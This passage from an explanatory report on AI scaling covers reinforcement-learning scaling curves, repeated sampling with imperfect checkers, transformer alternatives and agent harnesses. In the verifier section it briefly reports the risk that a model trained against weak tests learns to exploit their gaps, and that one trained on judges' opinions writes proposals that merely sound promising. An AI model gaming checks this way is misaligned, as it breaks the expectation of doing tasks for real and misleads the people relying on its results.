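4. The optimiser makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores slightly more likely and the tokens in the others slightly less likely.
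5. The updated model moves on to the next 48 problems.

In reinforcement learning, a model gets a single score for a whole attempt, even one of 10,000 tokens, and isn't told which reasoning steps were good. In pretraining, it is scored on every token. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, an essay from late 2025, that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth of the information that pretraining provides for the same compute.

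When all 16 attempts get the same verdict, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 will contain no success. Reinforcement learning therefore has to start from problems the base model can already solve occasionally, and a better base model makes more problems usable.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues measured the success rate on 1,000 problems they had held out of training, and fitted this formula:

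R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). In the longest run, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. These forecasts were good, but they extended to only two to three times the GPU-hours used to fit the curves.

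The estimated ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the same first half of the long run put the ceiling at 100%, or at 74% when the fit started a few thousand hours later. The S-curve gave 64.5% in both cases.

A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so its curve must eventually flatten. If it flattens near 100%, the test can no longer measure improvement, and the developer needs harder problems. A ceiling of 65% is worse, because the model still fails 35% of the time and more of the same training won't help. Pretraining loss also approaches a floor, but more slowly, since each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 29% of the remaining gap. In Khatri and colleagues' 16,000-hour runs, B was about 2 for their best recipe. At that value, a model has made 10% of its total gain at a third of M, 90% at three times M and 99% at ten times M, so nearly all the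 improvement happens within about one and a half orders of magnitude of compute.

The ceiling in reinforcement learning depends on the recipe, unlike the floor in pretraining, and some changes that take little extra compute can move it. In one comparison, computing the network's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, which more compute could not have done under the old settings. Other choices, such as how to average the scores or which problems to repeat, mostly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling. Larger batches and longer reasoning raised the ceiling but slowed early progress, so a team that compared recipes after a short run would have picked the one with the lower ceiling.

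In follow-up experiments, however, Khatri and colleagues removed single components from their finished recipe and the ceiling hardly moved, even without the higher precision. The fixes apparently compensate for one another, so it is safer to treat the ceiling as a property of the whole recipe, including the starting model. Their larger model surpassed the smaller one's results with a sixth of the compute.

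A year later, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the S-curve against a simpler straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the range used for fitting. When training ran nearly twice as long, a model trained only on mathematics kept to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but much less so for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues say Meta reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model also improved along a straight line.

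So a developer halfway through a stable run can predict the second half fairly well, which is useful to whoever is paying for the run. But calling this a "law" overstates the evidence. Nobody has shown that the same exponents hold across recipes, and we can't predict from the published evidence which of the two shapes a run will follow.

### Is it too expensive to continue?

Ord argues that reinforcement learning scales so poorly that it will soon stop being a practical way to make progress. The argument starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Both show accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, over about a hundredfold increase in compute. Using the extra compute for inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using it for reinforcement learning raised accuracy only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, getting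 from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later chart for o1 and o3 shows a similar rate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Developers could afford such increases because they had been spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. Suppose it costs 1% as much as pretraining. Spending ten times as much on it raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, an increase of 9%. But once the two cost the same, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times as much. xAI suggested in July 2025 that its Grok 4 had already reached that point. Ord expected other companies to reach it soon, and thought that cheap progress by this route would end after one or two more jumps, from using 10 or 100 times the compute.

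Some newer figures are consistent with this. In a table from Anthropic that oaoage reproduces, o1 has a capability score of 142.5. The switch to reasoning therefore brought 15.5 of the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, and the other 6.5 came with o3's tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

The slope that Ord measured is not universal, however. If we treat OpenAI's charts as part of an S-curve running from 0 to 100%, the exponent B is about 0.3, far below the 2 that Khatri and colleagues found. Part of the gap may arise because Khatri and colleagues drew their test problems from the same collection as their training problems, while OpenAI presumably trained on a much wider mixture than one competition's problems. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that an exponent measured in one setting will hold in the other.

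Progress has also not slowed as Ord's conclusion would suggest. Time horizons were still doubling every few months in November 2026. That doesn't refute the argument about reinforcement learning, because other things also improved. Ord assumed that pretraining had stalled, which was reasonable in 2025 but not after the acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in 2026.

凤凰网 reports McCandlish as saying that most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations each. Ord puts the pretraining of OpenAI's models at about 10^25. If Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and its budgets in 2025 were similar, those models cannot have had much more than ten times the reinforcement learning that Ord thought companies were approaching. Anthropic therefore seems to have improved its models without the enormous increases that Ord considered impossible. Ord was probably right about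 the compute needed to scale up the same training, but wrong to expect so little from better training methods and base models.

### Longer reasoning

A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces, so it cannot solve a problem that needs more than this if it must answer at once. If it writes out its reasoning, it can spread the work over thousands of tokens, read back its intermediate results and correct mistakes before it answers. Reinforcement learning helps the model do this better, because attempts in which it catches its own errors earn more reward.

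This makes it hard to tell which kind of scaling caused the improvement. Ord separates the effect of the training from that of longer reasoning by comparing Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model probably built from 3.6. When both used the same number of tokens, 3.7 was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from reasoning about 30 times as long, which 3.6 could not do productively.

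On several reasoning tests, Ord finds that using 100 times as much inference compute raises a model's score from about 20% to 80%. That is about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase, or 9 for each doubling. This is a rule of thumb drawn from a few charts, and Ord notes that scores level off earlier or rise more slowly for some combinations of model and test. The rate also can't continue for long, since scores can't exceed 100%.

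Longer reasoning raises the cost of every answer. A company that answers a billion routine questions a day cannot easily pay 30 times as much for each, while a laboratory that wants one proof may hardly notice the cost. The most capable version of a model will therefore be affordable for some uses long before others, and a benchmark score reported without the budget is a poor guide to what an ordinary user gets.

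### Many attempts at the same problem

Instead of letting a model think for longer, one can let it start again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that nearly always fails can look very capable to someone willing to run it a hundred times. If p is 5%, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten attempts, 64% in 20, 92% in 50 and 99.4% in 100.

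The formula applies to a single problem. Problems in a benchmark vary widely in difficulty, so using the average success rate for p greatly overestimates how many will be solved. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs on the first attempt. If every bug had been equally hard, it would have fixed 58% within five attempts. It fixed only 30%, because the extra attempts went mostly to bugs it was unlikely to fix.

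With 250 attempts, the model fixed 56%, which beat the best single-attempt result of the time, 43%. Current models score far higher than any of these results, but the study's other finding has lasted better. Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, rose smoothly over four orders of magnitude in the number of attempts. Brown and colleagues could usually describe it with the formula c = e^(ak^b), where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are fitted. Fitting this formula to the results for one and 250 attempts gives 27% for five attempts, close to the 30% they measured. They acknowledge that the fits are less exact than those for training and that some models depart from them.

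Reinforcement learning can use up part of this benefit in advance. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises one to 90% and drops the other to zero. Average success on a single attempt rises from 1% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model could solve only one. Cheng and colleagues saw this pattern often, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle their base model rarely solved, training raised success both on one attempt, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and on 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%.

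They also looked at how the models reached their answers. On 240 questions, the trained model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. About 13% of the trained model's answers followed a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that reinforcement learning teaches new methods, because a strategy that the base model uses 3% of the time has a 61% chance of not appearing in any of them.

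### Finding the good attempt

Generating many answers to a problem is of little use without a way to identify a correct one. Brown and colleagues found that a small Llama model produced a correct answer to 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems within 100 attempts and to 98.4% within 10,000. But when they chose the final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to rate answers, they missed nearly all of the extra successes, and the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

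If a program can check each answer, a user can pick out the correct ones from many attempts. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a mathematician can run a model as often as the budget allows and keep whatever passes. Most checkers are less strict. Software tests cover only the cases that their author thought of. If 5% of a model's attempts are right, and the tests pass all of those but also 5% of the wrong ones, a user who takes the first attempt that passes will get a wrong answer almost half the time.

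| Attempts allowed | At least one is right | User gets a right answer | User gets a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 31% |
| 20 | 64% | 45% | 42% |
| 100 | 99% | 51% | 49% |

Among attempts that pass the tests, the share that are right is p/(p + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of all attempts that are right and f is the share of wrong attempts that pass. Here it is 51%, however many attempts the user allows. A model that is right 60% of the time on its first attempt will therefore beat this one regardless of how many attempts this one gets. Cutting f from 5% to 1% would raise the share to 84%.

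Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this happens with real models. They used the ordinary tests from two programming benchmarks as the checker, then ran much more thorough tests on the programs that passed. Weaker models had more wrong programs among those that passed, and several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited compute.

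They then counted each wrong program that passed as a loss. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even if compute cost nothing. Programs for easy problems pass early, so later attempts go to hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program did much more harm than a correct one did good, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero.

These results come from short programming exercises and models from 2024. A minority of tasks with poor tests caused most of the trouble, so better tests would raise the limit. Weak tests also affect training, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever the checker accepts. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained against weak tests may learn to exploit their gaps instead of solving the tasks.

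### Work that no program can check

Controlled evidence is mixed on whether training a model on checkable problems also improves it at other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding coding problems improved performance on coding, but not on every other task.

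Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and it links this acceleration to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing matches only roughly, because the reasoning model o1 came out five months later. The other acceleration Epoch AI found was mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

In November 2026 METR tested models on work that is harder to check. It asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding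 and optimisation tasks.

Two kinds of task are a small sample of human judgement, and how bad a score of zero is depends on how many proposals from people the same staff would have liked. Kinniment and colleagues also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the models are behind on such tasks, but the weakness may not be permanent. Still, the way these models learn would lead one to expect this weakness. A choice of research direction may take a year to prove right or wrong, and the training described above needs 768 verdicts for every update. Developers can get quicker opinions from people or other models, but these judges can be wrong, and a model trained on their opinions may learn to write proposals that merely sound promising.

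## Whether the transformer will remain the core component

Scaling laws describe particular kinds of network, and nearly all the published curves for language come from transformers. Developers have changed so much of the original 2017 design that people disagree about whether some of the strongest open models are still transformers.

### The parts of a transformer and how they have changed

A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, a small network that works on each token separately. Both add their results to the token's list instead of overwriting it. This running total, called the residual stream, lets signals travel through dozens of layers without fading.

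The attention part computes three shorter lists from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update token t, it compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens up to t, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 (the softmax step), and takes a weighted average of the values:

output(t) = Σ softmax[q(t)·k(i)/√d] × v(i)

Here d is the length of a key. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because each token is compared with all the tokens before it, a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons and a text of a million tokens needs about 500 billion. The model must also keep the keys and values in memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters and an input of a million tokens, they take up roughly 320 gigabytes, according to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*.

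Developers have changed all of these parts. Mixture of experts splits the feed-forward part into many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 16 of its 896 networks, according to its developers' announcement (Kimi, 2026). DeepSeek-V4 widens the residual stream, and in Kimi K3 each layer sets how much it draws from each earlier one.

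Attention has changed the most. Some layers in DeepSeek-V4 merge the keys and values of every four tokens and attend only to the most relevant blocks, while others merge those of every 128 tokens and attend to all the blocks. With a million tokens of input, the larger version needs 27% of its predecessor's computation per token and 10% of its predecessor's memory, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

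Linear attention goes further and leaves out the softmax. The layer can then add everything it reads to one fixed grid of numbers, S, and look things up with a single multiplication:

S(t) = S(t−1) + v(t)k(t)ᵀ, and output(t) = S(t)q(t)

The computation per token no longer grows with the length of the text, but stored items can interfere with one another. Suppose keys are pairs of numbers and values are single numbers. After storing 3 under the key (1, 0) and 5 under (0, 1), the grid holds (3, 5), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 3. Storing 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), changes the grid to (9, 13), and the same query now returns 9. Newer versions use the delta rule, which computes what the grid already returns for the new key, here 5.8, and adds only the missing 4.2 under that key. The new key then returns exactly 10, and the query (1, 0) returns 5.5, which is closer to the correct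 value of 3 but still wrong.

Many developers now mix the two kinds of layer. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* and *LLM Architecture Gallery*, together with Hugging Face's article and DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), give these layer counts for open-weight models:

| Model | Layers that move information between tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 61 compressed attention |
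| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 69 linear attention, 24 full attention |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 38 compressed attention, 2 limited to nearby tokens |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 69 linear attention, 24 limited to 2,048 chosen tokens |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash (November 2026) | 37 compressed attention, 6 limited to chosen tokens |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48 linear attention, 16 full attention |

### Is one attention layer in four enough?

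Manifold's prediction-market question *Will the first AGI be a transformer?* counts a model as a transformer if attention, including linear attention, does most of the mixing between tokens. Kimi K3 easily qualifies under that rule, since 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention and the other 24 also use attention. But *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a layer very similar to K3's linear layers, Gated DeltaNet, and calls it a recurrent network, the family that includes the older LSTM. If K3's linear layers are also counted as recurrent, attention does the mixing in only 24 layers, and K3 does not qualify.

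Merrill and colleagues trained small networks to predict the results of short programs. Transformers were nearly perfect at recalling one entry from a long list but got much worse at following a long series of updates to a variable. Gated DeltaNet showed the opposite pattern. When a program first shuffled some pointers and then used them to look up an entry, only the hybrid, which has both kinds of layer, stayed nearly perfect. So the attention layers that remain, a quarter of the total, are useful for recall, which the other layers do badly.

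The hybrid's advantage depended on a setting that lets an update reverse the sign of a stored value as well as shrink it. Without the setting, its accuracy on the combined task fell to 57% at the hardest level. Merrill and colleagues point out that neither Qwen 3.5 nor Kimi Linear (the smaller model from which K3 descends) uses the setting, so the result may not carry over to them.

These hybrids keep the residual stream, the feed-forward layers, next-token training and some attention across the whole text, so "transformer-like" is a fair description. Someone who uses "transformer" only for the 2017 design could reasonably object.

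### The Frankle and Rush wager

Two researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a public bet on this question. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still leads in most benchmarked natural language processing tasks on 1 January 2027, according to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, which copies the bet's wording.

Rush took the other side partly because he was interested in S4, a state-space model related to recurrent networks, and partly because he was optimistic that a small laboratory could still come up with something radically new. But in October 2022 he told Chris Potts that he expected to lose (Potts, *Podcast episode*, 2022). He argued that companies plan very large training runs years ahead and would avoid major changes even if a better design existed. According to TubeGraph's summary of a later podcast, Frankle thinks the field found a design that works well and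 has had no compelling reason to leave it.

With less than four weeks to go, Frankle has almost certainly won on a broad reading. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that the series retains the transformer, and ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* describes every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 as a mixture-of-experts transformer. A commenter on Manifold reported that Rush accepts mixture of experts as long as the experts are transformers.

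Nobody outside the leading companies can settle the bet on a strict reading, because Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at its release, by its developers' account, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish layer-by-layer designs. The bet's loose wording may also help explain why forecasts differed so much. Forecasters on the site Metaculus (2024) gave transformers a 98% chance on a similar question, while the probability on Manifold's play-money market was 64%.

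Rush seems to have been right about the result but only partly right about the reason. Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, did risk replacing three-quarters of the attention layers in a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, after first trying the design at 48 billion parameters. According to *Kimi Linear*, the hybrid beat full attention in matched training runs on 1.4 trillion tokens.

### Steeper curves or lower ones

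A new architecture can lower the loss curve without changing its slope, or make the curve steeper if its compute saving grows with scale. Only a steeper curve would make today's scaling exponents unreliable for forecasting.

| Change | Compute saving at the small end of the test | Saving at the large end |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 7.9 times | 29 times |
| Standard transformer to a deeper, narrower one | 1.08 times | 1.08 times |
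| Standard transformer to one with an extra normalising step | 1.12 times | 1.25 times |
| Standard transformer to one that gains layers during training | 1.30 times | 1.55 times |

The LSTM figures come from Gundlach and colleagues, who also compared a modern transformer with one without four later improvements. The two curves had nearly the same slope, so seven years of refinements to activation functions, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedules had lowered the curve without making it steeper. All of these models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so applying the result to a leading model requires extrapolating very far.

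The other rows come from *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026), which tuned each design separately on budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. The most efficient model copies its middle layers partway through training and then trains the copies separately. A run with eight times the largest compute budget used in the fit reached a slightly lower loss than predicted. The network with the extra normalising step lost its steeper slope when it was trained with the standard transformer's settings instead of its own. Some earlier studies may have missed such changes because they didn't tune each design separately.

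In these tests, each tenfold increase in compute raised the growing model's advantage by about 9%. That helps a company that already leads but does little for an outsider, because a rival architecture that started half as efficient as the transformer and caught up at the same rate would need nearly eight tenfold increases to match it. Chen and colleagues also changed the slope while staying within the transformer family, so a steeper curve does not necessarily require a new architecture.

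The best evidence on hybrids favours a shift in the scaling curve over a change in its exponents. Merrill and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models of 60 million to about 1 billion parameters, and could not distinguish their exponents statistically. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the data term had a coefficient of 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. The transformer therefore needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) = 1.77 times as many tokens to reduce that term to the same value. In a full-size run with 7 billion parameters, the hybrid reached the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens.

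A hybrid's performance also depends on which recurrent layer it uses. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* reports that hybrids with Mamba2, a state-space layer, did worse than the ordinary transformer in the same experiments, and that the gaps persisted as the models grew.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on the details of the architecture, although existing theory only partly explains this. Networks that predict the forces between atoms are an exception, according to *Coupled Scaling* (2026), because building in the symmetries of physical space changes their exponents. Nobody knows of a comparably clean symmetry in ordinary prose. Liu and Gore think the exponents are nearly universal among present language models, but they suggest looking for a different class of network with better exponents.

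### What keeps it in place, and what might not

Beren Millidge, who has trained models and writes about machine learning, suggests that the transformer may be the first member of a broad class of general sequence networks, and is one of the simplest. Attention can relate any token to any other and assumes very little about the data. During training, a transformer can process all positions in a text at once, whereas an LSTM must process them in order. If the class is broad, other members might have done nearly as well, and the transformer holds its position partly because it came first. Rush described how such a lead reinforces itself. Manufacturers build hardware for the design that works, which makes that design cheaper and, in turn, makes alternatives harder to test. Modern linear layers fit into this cycle because they also train in parallel and can replace attention layers in existing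 software.

The most familiar objection to the transformer is the time and memory it needs for long inputs, and that objection has lost force. For 32,000 tokens, Merrill and colleagues calculate that an ordinary attention layer stores 512 mebibytes and a Gated DeltaNet layer about 1. Dubach cites a proof that attention must take quadratic time unless a conjecture in complexity theory is false. OpenAI's AI refuted that conjecture in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The proof therefore no longer rules out a faster way to compute attention, though the refutation does not supply one. Developers had in any case found it easier to compute something else that works about as well.

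A deployed transformer also doesn't learn from its work. After it figures out a company's peculiar accounting rules, its parameters are unchanged. The linear layers in a hybrid do update a memory as they process an input, and the delta rule is in effect a small learning step. But the memory normally starts empty with each new input, so a hybrid has almost the same problem.

The gap in data efficiency is far larger. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, at least 360,000 times as many (counting a token as a word). The comparison is inexact, since children also see and touch things and no child learns 100 languages, but it suggests that much more data-efficient learning is possible. The hybrid's factor of 1.77 is tiny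 compared with that gap, so the known rivals give little reason to think that replacing attention would close it.

### Rivals that change the task

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objects mainly to what language models learn to predict. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argues that an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions in an abstract form. For example, a model of traffic should predict whether the car ahead will brake, but it needn't predict how every leaf beside the road will move.

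Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta tested a version of this idea in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained a model on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new laboratories 65% to 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the method learns something useful from little robot data, but the model's abilities are much narrower than a language model's. Its video encoder is itself a transformer, so the transformer could survive even if LeCun is right about next-token prediction.

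Text diffusion models also change the task. They start from text with many tokens hidden and fill in several at a time, in any order. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie, Zhu et al., 2024) found that their loss fell at about the same rate as that of ordinary models, but that they needed about 16 times the compute to reach the same loss. Millidge suggests this is because they learn mainly from examples with a moderate share of tokens hidden, since the problem is impossible when nearly everything is hidden and trivial when almost nothing is.

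Diffusion models may do better than ordinary autoregressive models when text is scarce. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion models could keep gaining from the same text for around 100 passes, whereas autoregressive models get most of the benefit from the first few. A company with plenty of chips and too little text might accept the extra computation. Diffusion models also usually consist of transformer layers, and Rush told Potts that he wasn't sure how the bet should treat them.

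Sara Hooker's essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* disputes the belief that bigger is better. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) summarises her argument as showing that small recent models keep beating much larger old ones. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion. This is strong evidence against judging models by their size, but weaker evidence against scaling compute, because Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual estimate, which multiplies parameters by training tokens, Falcon had 22 times as many parameters but took only about five times as much compute to train. Both models are transformers, so the comparison can't show that the architecture has reached its limits.

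### Three different predictions

The prediction that the transformer's exact design will last has already partly failed. Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen, which are among the leading open models of 2026, do not use full attention in every layer. This did little to undermine forecasts of scaling, because the replacements mostly shifted the scaling curve by a modest factor.

Large trained networks are much more likely to last than the transformer itself. LSTMs, hybrids, diffusion models and LeCun's world models all learn their parameters from large amounts of data. If one of them displaced the transformer, researchers would have to measure its scaling curves, but Sutton's argument for methods that exploit computation would still apply.

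Whether learned components stay central is a separate question, and the answer depends on how centrality is measured. Share of the code is a poor measure, since Sculley and colleagues estimated that machine learning makes up 5% or less of a mature system. A better test is to remove a component and see what the system can still do. A coding agent makes more mistakes without its test runner, but it can do nothing without its neural network. By this standard, the network stays central even if the company running the agent switches to a different supplier's model every month.

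Hooker also observes that developers now connect their models to ordinary software such as Python interpreters. The network remains just as central as long as it selects what to run and interprets the results. But suppose an insurer uses a model to write a claims program, checks the program thoroughly, and then runs it on a million claims without using the model again. The running system doesn't include the network that was essential to building it. If AI gets good enough at writing conventional software, some of the most reliable systems it produces may contain no neural network.

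## The software around the model and how much it changes results

A language model only produces tokens, so everything an agent does in the world goes through its harness, the software around the model. Developers put a great deal of work into this software, and popular harnesses get more than two new releases a day, as Liu and Han note in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026). Researchers disagree about how much this work improves results. Some who changed only the harness found no measurable difference in success rate, while others found a difference of 80 percentage points.

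### One turn of the loop

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, defines a harness as three procedures. C builds the model's input, U carries out the model's action and records what happened, and T decides when to stop. The state is everything the harness keeps track of, such as the history, the files and the remaining budget. Until T(state) = 1, the harness repeats:

context = C(state), action = the model's output given the context, (result, new state) = U(state, action)

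Suppose the coding agent that is repairing the shop's sales tax has just read the file that calculates discounts. Its next turn goes like this:

1. Build the context. The harness assembles the general instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the developer's report and the history so far, including the file. If all this exceeds the context window, the most text the model can take in at once, the harness has to shorten something or leave it out.
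2. Call the model. The harness sends the context to the model, usually over the internet, and receives the output, which may include private reasoning.
3. Parse the reply. The harness looks for a request in an agreed format, such as the name of an editing tool followed by the old line and the new one. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, nothing happens to the file and the harness prepares an error message.
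4. Run the tool. The harness checks that the agent has permission for the edit, asks the developer if necessary, and changes the file.
5. Return the result. The harness adds the tool's output to the history. Tests can print thousands of lines, so many harnesses cut long outputs, and a careless cut can remove the one line that names the failing test.
6. Decide whether to stop. The loop usually ends when a reply contains no tool request, or when the agent reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. Here the tests have not run yet, so the loop continues.

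The model's only record of earlier turns is what the harness puts back into its input. If the harness loses something important in step 1 or step 5, the model has to work it out again or guess, and an observer may attribute any resulting mistake to poor reasoning.

### The parts and their names

Gu divides an agent into six components. One is the model, which Gu calls the reasoning substrate, and the other five make up the harness. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and sorted it into seven subsystems, which largely match Gu's components. Their scheme adds one subsystem for communicating with different companies' models and another for letting users extend the harness. The table pairs Gu's five harness components with examples from their study.

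| Component | Job | Simplest form | An elaborate form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration loop | Alternates model calls and actions, and stops | A loop around one tool | OpenHands keeps a permanent log of events and runs actions in parallel |
| Context constructor | Chooses what the model sees | The whole history, in order | Gemini CLI condenses the history using a graph |
| Memory store | Keeps facts for later | Nothing beyond the current history | Codex maintains notes from one session to the next |
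| Skill routing | Offers tools and helper agents | A command line | Claude Code has 43 tools and loads some only when needed |
| Verification and governance | Checks and limits actions | Caps on cost and steps | Codex combines fixed rules, a model that reviews requests, and a sandbox |

The simplest forms all come from mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines. Its reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, are in the same range as those of harnesses about a thousand times its size. Barbaste and colleagues caution that developers reported these scores themselves, on different dates and with different models. Still, a working agent evidently needs very little harness code.

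Gu answers the objection that most harnesses are the same loop once the model is fixed by arguing that their designers have solved context, memory and auditing in quite different ways. But different designs can produce similar results, and the designs are also becoming more alike. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions about three months apart and found that OpenAI's Codex had copied, word for word, Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks, the points where users can insert their own commands.

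### When something essential is missing

The largest differences appear when one harness lacks something the model needs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports results for the same model in two harnesses. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 98.6% in the other, at about $17,000. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% in the other.

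Between moves, the standard harness keeps only the notes that the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, and it replaces a long history with a summary, a step called compaction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens.

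OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize ran the Astra comparison itself, found an even larger gap, and now publishes both results. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons fairer, while the Provider Adapter is closer to how people use the model. Someone who saw only the 62.7% score would have concluded that Astra was far worse at learning unfamiliar games than it is in OpenAI's own products.

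*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited the context to 20,480 tokens to create a milder shortage of memory. Claude Code's opening instructions and tool descriptions alone would fill about four-fifths of that. One version of the harness kept the whole conversation in order, while the other shortened old tool results as space ran out and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With the same model, the second version raised the number of tasks fully solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. Three other models also improved.

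Compressing the context can lower scores when the model doesn't need it. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested them on ProgramBench, where the agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. Compression cut input tokens by 54% for one model and 77% for another, and their scores fell by 4.9 and 3.9 points. It probably removed requirements the models needed later. Unlike Lewis's agents, which would have run out of room without compression, these had plenty of room left.

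A bad connection between the harness and the benchmark can have an even larger effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% when a minimal adapter connected it to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete adapter. A developer who saw only the lower score might have spent months improving the wrong component.

### Complete harnesses compared

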